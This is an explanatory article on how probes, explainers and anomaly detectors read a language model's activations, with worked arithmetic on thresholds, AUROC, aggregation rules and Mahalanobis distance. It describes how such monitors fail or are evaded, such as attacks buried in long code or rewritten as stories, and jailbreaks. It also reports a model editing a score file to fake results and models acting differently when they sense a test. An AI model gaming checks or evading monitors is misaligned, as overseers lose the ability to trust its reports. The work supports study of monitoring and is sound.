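# Reading a deployed language model from the inside: how reliable are interpretability and anomaly-detection tools, and how well do they resist manipulation?

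## What can be read inside a language model, and who can read it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, computing at every step how likely each possible next piece is. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability is the field that examines such numbers to find out how a model arrives at its output. It began as basic research, and companies have since moved some of its simplest tools into live services. For example, Google DeepMind developed small classifiers that read the activations of Gemini, Google's main model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) calls safety monitoring a common production use of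 such classifiers, but cites only the Gemini work for this claim.

An organisation that runs or buys a language model might want to use the model's activations to raise an alarm when something goes wrong and to explain what the model was computing at the time. It can do either only if it has access to the activations and the tools for reading them are good enough.

### One prompt, layer by layer

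Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. Here the split gives roughly one token per word, so about eleven. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the position of "is" can take something up from "legs" and "webs". A second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the list that is already there:

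list after the layer = list before it + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation here means the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer.

Attention can use only the current and earlier positions, so only the final position, "is", can draw on the whole prompt. After the last layer, the model multiplies that position's list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It selects a token, here "8", appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

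Even small models produce a lot of numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. That makes 131,072 unlabeled numbers for each token, and about 1.4 million for the eleven tokens about spiders.

Yet some activations can be interpreted. To get from the prompt to "8", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looked for that step in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which vocabulary words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. At the intermediate layers, the lens returned "spider". When the researchers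 swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the model was using the representation the lens had detected.

The reading depends on the tool, however. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tested two tools on a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. With the J-lens, "spiders" was the top-ranked word at layers 22 to 24, and body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. The older logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it had come out of the last layer, gave "been", "not" and "a" at the lower layers. It showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Nobody reads an activation directly, and every tool relies on an assumption about how the numbers encode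 their content.

### Probes, anomaly detectors and explainers

A probe is built to detect a property that its builder has chosen in advance. The builder collects activations from examples with and without the property and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then scores new activations for that one property. A spider probe would probably have given the prompt above a high score, but only because somebody had thought of spiders beforehand and gathered examples. The blog Astral Codex Ten similarly complains that a cat probe built from certain contexts may favor those contexts and miss a cat that appears as a metaphor. A high score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information, which is why the ant substitution matters.

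The person responsible for a system often cannot name the danger in advance. An anomaly detector instead learns what activations look like in normal use and flags departures from that. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many variants on models with planted quirks. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Detectors can also flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless, such as an innocent question about spiders in a system that handles insurance claims.

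Explainers give open-ended descriptions of what the model is representing at a given point. The J-lens produces a ranked list of words, sparse autoencoders break an activation into a few active features from a large learned set, and natural language autoencoders produce a description in sentences. Such output is useful to an investigator. In one case from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), testers had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the J-lens returned "manipulation". A person still has to interpret that word and decide how much weight to give it as evidence.

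Whether a tool counts as an explainer or a probe depends more on how it is used than on how it works. *Verbalizable Representations* also uses its lens, an explainer, as a probe by checking whether the score for a single lens direction, such as the one for "spider", exceeds a set level.

### What a text monitor sees

The obvious alternative to reading activations is a text monitor, a classifier that uses only prompts, outputs or the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. It is often a second language model with written instructions. It needs no access to activations, and its output can include reasons in ordinary language. Kramár and colleagues regard language models as inherently better than probes at handling unfamiliar kinds of input, because they are so general. But they object that a monitor about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of the service. A probe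 is far cheaper because it reuses activations the main model has already computed.

There is also some evidence that probes and text classifiers fail on different cases. *Activation Monitoring* found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers and no correlation between their errors. If that holds in live traffic, running both should catch more than either alone.

The main reason to look inside a language model is to detect what it doesn't write down. One example is evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model is treating its situation as a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which internal tools put unwritten evaluation awareness at 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for the kind the model wrote out. The gap suggests that reading only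 the model's output may miss evaluation awareness, but the 6.5% figure comes from probes and an explainer, which make errors, so it can't be treated as a count of hidden thoughts.

### Who can get at the activations

Whoever controls the computer a model runs on can read all of its activations. A developer can do this with its own models, and so can anyone who downloads a model with open weights, meaning one whose learned parameters the developer has published, and runs it on their own hardware. This is how an outside writer could trace the concept of spiders through Gemma. A company that uses an open model through a hosting service sees no activations unless the host passes them on.

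The customer of a closed service has less access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts, the document store and a record of the assistant's actions, but it cannot inspect the model. The provider can, and could test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who arrives afterwards has only inputs and outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun judge that the firm's position is the most common one in practice, and the one from which people most often first detect an incident.

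Even a willing provider may no longer have the activations, because systems rarely store them. They take up too much space. At two bytes per number, the 32-layer model described above generates about 260 megabytes of residual-stream activations for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. A provider can often recompute them by running the saved text through the model again, but only if it has kept the exact text and model version. A monitor that runs during the conversation doesn't need stored activations, and it can read far fewer of them. The Gemini probes, for example, read one layer from the middle of the network.

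So the customer depends on what the provider chooses to run and report, and the provider chooses based on its own concerns. A probe for cyberattack requests protects Google and the public against certain users, but it would not help the advisory firm find out whether its own assistant is misleading clients.

Outside evaluators have access somewhere in between, but sources disagree on what to call it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the internals, which can include activations, and white-box access as access to the full system, including weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also puts activations within grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, however,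 use "grey-box" for the advisory firm, which has logs but no access to internals. A contract that promises grey-box access therefore leaves unclear whether the evaluator will see activations, unless it mentions them explicitly.

In practice, outsiders often get only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access depends on the developer's discretion and that access to internals is highly limited. Apollo Research, which has a stake because it tests models for frontier developers before release, wants outside evaluators to receive activations and whatever else a developer's own evaluators use. It notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators. Apollo's minimum requirements also include the model's raw written reasoning, since outsiders cannot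 assume they will get even the text that a text monitor would read.

### Counting the errors

Probes, anomaly detectors and most text monitors that produce a score need a threshold, the score above which they raise an alarm. In an invented example, a monitor gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of 100 conversations, 20 of which are actually harmful and 80 harmless.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Miss rate | False positive rate |
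|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 78 | 8 of 20 = 40% | 2 of 80 = 2.5% |

The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both rows show the same monitor, but raising the threshold cut the false alarms from eight to two and doubled the misses. Choosing between the rows requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because real attacks are very rare. With so few attacks, even a low false positive rate can leave a live service with far more false alarms than true ones.

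Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, 20 harmful and 80 harmless conversations make 1,600 possible pairs. If the harmful conversation scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 may still miss most attacks when its threshold is set to keep false alarms at a tolerable level.

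### Accident and attack

All these measures describe performance on a particular set of cases, and the cases can change. A tool is reliable if it stays correct under ordinary variation, such as longer documents or new topics, and adversarially robust if it stays correct while someone is trying to cause an error.

The Gemini experiments show that improving a probe's reliability can do little for its resistance to manipulation. A basic probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens in a prompt missed 13.7% of short attack requests. It missed 99.1% of other attack requests placed in very long prompts full of computer code. This is a failure of reliability because it can happen without any attempt to fool the probe, since programmers paste long code into chatbots every day. A better design cut the misses on long prompts to 3.0%. But the improved probe missed 8.6% of short attacks in their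 plain form and 42.5% after Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each one as part of a story.

Accidental failures and deliberate evasion overlap, since somebody who learns that long prompts defeat a monitor will start sending long prompts. They differ in who picks the cases. Ordinary users send a broad mixture of prompts, so an average error rate over a fair sample of their traffic is informative. But an attacker can try many versions of a request and keep the one that works, so the worst case within the attacker's reach matters much more than the average.

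## How does a probe turn activations into an alarm?

The basic Gemini probe missed almost every attack buried in long code because it averaged its scores over all the tokens in the prompt. To build a probe, a developer collects labelled examples, records the model's activations on them, fits a set of weights, chooses a rule, such as averaging, for combining the token scores into one, and sets a threshold. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and doing it shows where several kinds of failure come from.

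### Examples and layers

A probe learns its property entirely from examples, so it can also learn anything that happens to accompany the property in those examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, when they built a probe for "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write the examples, but its first attempts relied too much on a few telltale words. So they had it invent situations first, then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also ran a simple word-counting classifier over the results and removed examples whose labels were obvious from words like "minor" or "trivial".

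Harmless examples need as much care as harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues included innocent questions that look like attacks, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. Without such cases, a probe for cyberattacks could flag all talk of hacking.

The labels often come from another model. GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes data, and the researchers checked some of the labels by hand. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a probe to reproduce the scores of a much larger text classifier, but found yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

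The builder then runs every example through the model and records the activations. The builder finds which layer to read by trial and error. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open 80-layer model from Meta, and chose layer 31. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list. In their tests, about 1.4% of attacks got past this probe, and versions that read fewer layers did worse.

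Recording activations can be the most awkward part of training a probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving activations out of the processor's fast memory took so long that it was better to recompute them during training. For the Gemini team, training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

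### Fitting the weights

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and z is the raw score, which researchers call a logit. A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The first number in the activation then counts towards "harmful" and the second counts against it. The sigmoid function converts the logit to a value between 0 and 1:

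p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To fit the weights, the builder needs a measure of how wrong the probe is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, where y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For three tokens with different activations, the calculation gives:

| Activation | Logit z | Sigmoid p | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
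| (0, 1) | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| (3, 1) | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The loss is small when p is close to the correct label and grows quickly as p approaches the wrong one. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. For a single example, each step is proportional to (y − p) times x. Suppose the middle token, which has a p of 0.5, comes from a harmful example. Then y is 1 and y − p is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the weights move from (2, −1) to (2.25, −1) and the constant moves from −1 to −0.5. The same token now has a logit of 0.625 and a p of 0.65, which is closer to the correct value of 1. Training repeats this over the whole dataset many times, 1,000 in the case of the Gemini probes.

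A label usually applies to a whole prompt, since nobody has marked which tokens are harmful. The Llama and Gemini teams therefore combined the token scores and calculated the loss on the result.

The builder can also skip the training loop and compute w directly, by subtracting the average activation of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones. The result is called the difference-in-means direction, and it points from a typical harmless activation to a typical harmful one. Probes that use it are also called mass-mean probes. If the harmful average is (2, 0.5) and the harmless average is (0, 1.5), the difference is (2, −1), the same w as above. Placing the boundary halfway between the two averages, at (1, 1), gives b = −1.

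The shortcut is quick and has little capacity to fit chance patterns in a small dataset, but it ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages. If one of the numbers varies for an unrelated reason, such as the language of the prompt, the shortcut still gives it full weight, while a fitted probe can learn to discount it. When both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in every direction, no other linear direction separates them better.

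### From many token scores to one

A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 logits, but the monitor has to make one decision. The three tokens in the table scored −2, 0 and 4. Now suppose that 97 more tokens follow them, each with the activation (0, 1) and so a logit of −2, much as pasted code might follow a harmful request. Five common rules give very different results:

| Rule | Combined score, 3 tokens | Combined score, 100 tokens |
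|---|---|---|
| Mean of all logits | 0.67 | −1.92 |
| Peak of an exponential moving average (α = 0.5) | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Attention, with query (1, 0) | 3.45 | −0.97 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means (window of 2) | 2 | 2 |

The mean gives every token equal weight, so the harmless tokens in the long prompt outweigh the harmful one. With a threshold of 0, the probe would flag the short prompt but not the long one, although both contain the same request.

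An exponential moving average is a running score that gives more weight to recent tokens. At each token, the new average is α times the current logit plus (1 − α) times the previous average, starting from zero. With α = 0.5, the average after each of the first three tokens is −1, −0.5 and 1.75. It then falls towards −2, but the monitor uses the highest value reached. If the 97 harmless tokens had come first, the peak would have been about 1.5, so padding before the request lowers the score only slightly.

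An attention probe learns a second list of weights, the query q, which determines how much each token counts. A token's share is proportional to e^(q·x). In the example, the three tokens get relative weights of 1, 1.65 and 20.1, so the third dominates and the combined score is 3.45. But the 97 extra tokens each have a weight of 1, so together they outweigh the third token. Doubling the query's strength would keep the score at 2.81 despite the extra tokens, though a long enough prompt would dilute that as well. The monitor can compute the score quickly during a live conversation by keeping running totals of the weighted scores and the weights, then dividing the first total by the second whenever a score is needed.

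Taking the maximum score avoids dilution, but it gives harmless text more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 100 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but a similar tradeoff appeared in the Gemini tests. Replacing the mean with the peak of a moving average cut the miss rate on long attack prompts from nearly 100% to 1.7%, but raised the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%.

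Taking the maximum of rolling means is a compromise. The probe averages the logits inside a short window, slides the window along the text and keeps the highest average. This limits how much one odd token can raise the score and prevents distant padding from lowering it. The window must be short enough to avoid diluting a short request but long enough to smooth out noise. McKenzie and colleagues used 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues used 10, with learned attention weights inside each window, and chose this combination for most of their further experiments.

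The two teams disagree about the best rule, probably because they were looking for different things. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole of it, while a request for attack code may take up one sentence in a million tokens. On the high-stakes data, attention did best, closely followed by the plain mean and a "softmax" rule that gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. Using only the last token did badly throughout. The choice can matter much more than the random starting point for training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. Picking the best start lowered the weighted error by a median of 0.003, while moving from the linear mean probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

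### Where to put the threshold

A sigmoid value of 0.5, which corresponds to a combined logit of zero, is rarely a good threshold for raising the alarm. The sigmoid value is a probability only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are harmful. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe was not well calibrated, and that the scores where it was least certain were not centred on 0.5. The mix of cases also changes between training and use. Their training and test sets were designed to separate high from low stakes, and half the cases in the test sets were high-stakes, which would not be true of any ordinary stream of conversations.

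Builders therefore set the threshold using separate data. Cunningham and colleagues decided how many false alarms they could accept, then set the threshold so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. With 100,000 such conversations, the threshold would be about the 100th-highest score.

The Gemini team instead minimised the weighted sum of errors described earlier, counting a false alarm on an innocent security question less than half as much as a missed attack. The team accepted that the probe would sometimes flag a security student so that it could catch more attacks. A company that sells a model to security professionals would presumably weight these errors differently, and could do so without retraining the probe.

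### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Cunningham and colleagues built a probe that reads Claude's activations as the model writes, so that the system can cut off a dangerous answer partway through. The probe is meant to detect answers that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, particularly when a user has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the model's safeguards. Monitoring an answer as it is being written creates two difficulties that don't arise with finished text.

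A single false alarm ends the reply, so a brief spike anywhere in an answer of several thousand tokens would be enough to stop it. The researchers therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 4, the average is −1.6, which is too low to trigger the alarm. Six of the 16 tokens would have to score 4 before the average rose above zero. In live use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

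The other difficulty is that each label covers the whole exchange. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph about chemistry, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. An ordinary loss applied at every token trains the probe to score the shared paragraph as harmful in one reply and harmless in the other. The probe can do no better than score it 0.5 in both, even though the paragraph is harmless.

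They solved this by weighting the loss towards tokens that the probe already scores as harmful. Each token's loss gets a weight proportional to e^(z/τ), where z is now the smoothed logit and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. For smoothed logits of −2, 0 and 4, the weights are 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.035, compared with 0.95 for a plain average, because the low scores at the start hardly count. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.95 instead of 1.61, because nearly all the weight falls on the token that would have caused a false alarm. Training therefore allows the probe to give innocent openings a low score until the harmful part appears, but penalises confident mistakes heavily.

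The researchers tested versions with smoothing, weighting, both, or neither. The most attacks succeeded with neither, fewer with one, and the fewest with both. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

The full probe beat a small text classifier on this test and nearly matched a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic had invited to break its safeguards, none of whose exchanges had been used in training. That makes it a fairly demanding test of new attacks, but it uses a fixed set of old conversations, so it can't measure what people would try against this particular probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which would mostly affect chemists and biologists.

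### What each token costs

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for every number it reads, so the number of operations per token is:

2 × number of layers read × width of each layer

The width is how many numbers one activation contains. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the formula gives 666,624 operations per token, based on the 62 layers and width of 5,376 shown in Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025), a post on Google's developer blog. Cunningham and colleagues use the same model as their example but wrongly give it 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which yields about 377,000 operations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) supports the larger width. It lists 1,416 million parameters for the table that turns tokens into numbers, or about 5,400 for each of some 262,000 vocabulary entries.

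The error understates the probe's compute by a factor of 1.8, but it doesn't change the conclusion. A text classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion operations per token, 12,000 times as many as the probe. Reading only one layer takes even less compute. Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192, so applying one set of weights to one layer takes 16,384 operations per token. A text classifier with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion, hence McKenzie and colleagues' claim that probes are a million times more efficient.

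Both comparisons treat the activations as free, which is true only for a provider that monitors its own model. A customer screening conversations with a closed model could run the text through an open model and probe that, but would also have to pay to run the open model. The formula also excludes the cost of labelling examples and investigating alarms. The computing bill for the whole high-stakes project, including failed experiments, was about $7,000.

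### A test on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe only on conversations written by GPT-4o. They then tested it on six datasets from other sources, which included medical notes, mental health posts, conversations with tool-using assistants and prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. They compared the probe with text classifiers built on Llama and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Some of these classifiers were given only written instructions, and others were trained on the same synthetic data as the probe. One author also lists an affiliation with Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in their success.

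The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, though the largest models did better. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best text classifier. Among 10,000 conversations of which 100 were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and miss 57 high-stakes conversations. The paper concludes that neither probes nor most of the text classifiers could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. It suggests running the probe at a much looser threshold, with false positive rates of 20 to 40%, and passing the flagged cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

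Performance was also uneven. On one dataset, the probe beat every text classifier except the largest, but on the mental health posts it did worse than nearly all of them, and the researchers don't know why. An organisation with a similar use would want to find out about such a weakness before deployment. Extra training data is a fairly easy remedy where it is available. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the 70-billion-parameter classifier prompted with written instructions. The researchers didn't give the trained text classifiers the same extra examples, so this doesn't show that probes make better use of them.

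Some of the errors show what the probe had learned. It flagged a message about someone who had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could fail on prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering". In another prompt, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the attention weights used to combine the token scores favoured "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the prompt as low-stakes.

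The headline score probably overstates the probe's performance somewhat. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by learning to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than the actual stakes. Human annotators largely agreed with the labels, which reduces this worry. However, the researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets, which a live service can't do. Real traffic contains many conversations that are moderately risky or hard to classify, and errors would presumably be most common there.

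### Catching a model that cheats

The same steps can produce a monitor for the model's own conduct. Such a monitor can look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by cheating instead of doing the task, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it edited a score file. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that uses sparse autoencoders to break activations into features, then applies linear classifiers to those features to score each token.

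Signs of cheating often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the final output, and they persisted while the model wrote out its reasoning. The main attraction of reading activations here is that an early warning could let an operator stop an agent before it submits false results. Asking a model to reason longer could also strengthen these signs when the reward was loosely specified, so longer reasoning may not make a model more honest.

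The timing differed between models, though each model's pattern stayed about the same whether its reasoning was short or long. A combination rule that suits one model may therefore work poorly for another. Averaging over the whole response could hide a brief signal, while a signal that builds slowly might never produce a sharp peak. The experiments covered only one reward-hacking benchmark and a few model families, and according to the paper, the features and classifiers may be less stable on other data. Before relying on such a monitor, an operator would need to collect examples of cheating from its own model and tasks, which are harder to get than dangerous questions from users.

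## How can a detector flag behaviour for which it has no examples?

An operator with no examples of cheating can still build an anomaly detector, because the detector needs only normal activity, which a working service produces continuously. The operator gathers activity there is reason to trust, models how the language model's activations are distributed during it, scores each new case by its distance from that distribution, and chooses the score that will trigger an alarm.

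### Measuring distance from normal

Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this, because some of the numbers in an activation vary a lot in normal use and others hardly at all. The usual remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares each departure with the normal amount of variation:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new activation and μ is the mean of the trusted ones. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. If the numbers vary independently, the calculation reduces to dividing each number's squared departure from its mean by its variance, adding up the results and taking the square root.

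If each activation had just two numbers, with a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, the point (3, 0) would score √(9/4) = 1.5 and the point (0, 2) would score √(4/0.25) = 4. The point (0, 2) is much more anomalous, even though it is nearer to the mean in ordinary distance. The second number has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so a value of 2 is four standard deviations from the mean.

The covariance matrix also lets the detector catch unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so that one is usually high when the other is. Then (1, 1) scores 1.03 and (1, −1) scores 4.47, although both points are the same straight-line distance from the mean.

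If two independent numbers each follow a bell curve, the share of trusted cases beyond a distance D is e^(−D²/2). About a third of normal cases would score above 1.5 and about 1 in 3,000 above 4, and a cut-off of 3.03 would flag 1% of them. Real activations fit bell curves less well, so builders can instead set the cut-off from the scores of trusted cases. That controls the false positive rate on similar cases, but the miss rate remains unknown because the trusted data contains no examples of the behaviour the detector should catch.

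Real activations are also much longer. With 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a small sample. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, need only 200 trusted examples because they ignore most of the correlations. They record how the activation of the prompt's last token changes from each layer to the next. For each change, they compute a Mahalanobis distance that treats the numbers as independent. A 32-layer model gives 32 scores, which they combine using a second Mahalanobis distance that includes the correlations between scores. The covariance matrix for this step has only 528 distinct entries.

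The monitor classifies each prompt before the model writes its first word, and slows the service by less than 0.1%. Min and colleagues set the cut-off to flag 10% of trusted examples, but in their tests with planted triggers, the monitor flagged 12 to 16% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the model.

### A normal answer reached in an unusual way

A model can reach a correct answer by working it out or by following a bad rule that happens to be right this time, and a person who reads only the answer can't tell which. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, aims to identify when a model produced an output in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal. The detector only has to flag departures from the model's usual process, so nobody has to understand that process in full.

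Johnston and colleagues tested the idea on "quirky" models, which they trained to answer questions in two ways, depending on the character named in the prompt. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science, the sentiment of a text and several other topics. The models learned to answer correctly for "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb for "Bob-like" names. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output alone doesn't always show which method the model used.

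An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, and a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on it. But a detector could do well by checking only whether the prompt contained "Alice", so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind. They trained their detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve names of each kind. The normal test cases differed from the trusted ones in name, difficulty and content, much as new traffic differs from old in a real service. On nearly every task, the extra names made detection harder or no easier.

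The simplest detectors read activations from the residual stream. Others used attribution patching, which quickly estimates how much the answer would change if one part of the network produced, for example, its average output instead of its actual one. The researchers hoped that some part of the model switches it between Alice's and Bob's methods and would have an unusual effect on Bob-like prompts. A variant, probe shift, estimated how such changes would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answers. Other detectors used sparse autoencoder features, activations that another network had reshaped into a simpler distribution, or how far the answer moved when the prompt suggested a different one.

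The detectors scored cases using the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which measures whether a case lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. Those using sparse autoencoders also counted the active features that had never been active in the trusted data. These "online" detectors learned only from trusted data, while "offline" detectors could also analyse the unlabelled test cases as a batch. One offline method, quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data does.

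The best online detectors averaged about 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models. The Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.82 and 0.74. Quantum entropy did better, at 0.94 and 0.79, but a method that needs a batch of anomalies can't stop the first one. The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
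|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
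| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

These figures seem to cover only the online detectors, since quantum entropy reached 0.98 on sentiment with Mistral.

On arithmetic, at least one detector was almost perfect for each model. On Llama's other tasks, most detectors did about as well as guessing. This is partly because Llama never learned Bob's method on some of those tasks, so there was nothing to detect. The paper is inconsistent about which tasks Llama didn't learn, but it counts population and sentiment as learned, and detectors did badly on both. The science questions were an unusually hard test, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

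Some of the good scores are also questionable. Detectors did well on modular addition with Mistral, but the type of name had little effect on that model's answers, so the detectors may have detected the type of name in the prompt rather than a different way of calculating. However, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral scored 0.83 where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 where they would differ. It could therefore detect Bob's method without a wrong answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do.

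Running several activation-based detectors together would probably add little, because they succeeded and failed in the same cases. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, for example, had a correlation of 0.97. Many of the best scores also depended on choosing the right layer, which an operator with no known anomalies has no good way to do. Because no detector worked across all models and tasks, Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests.

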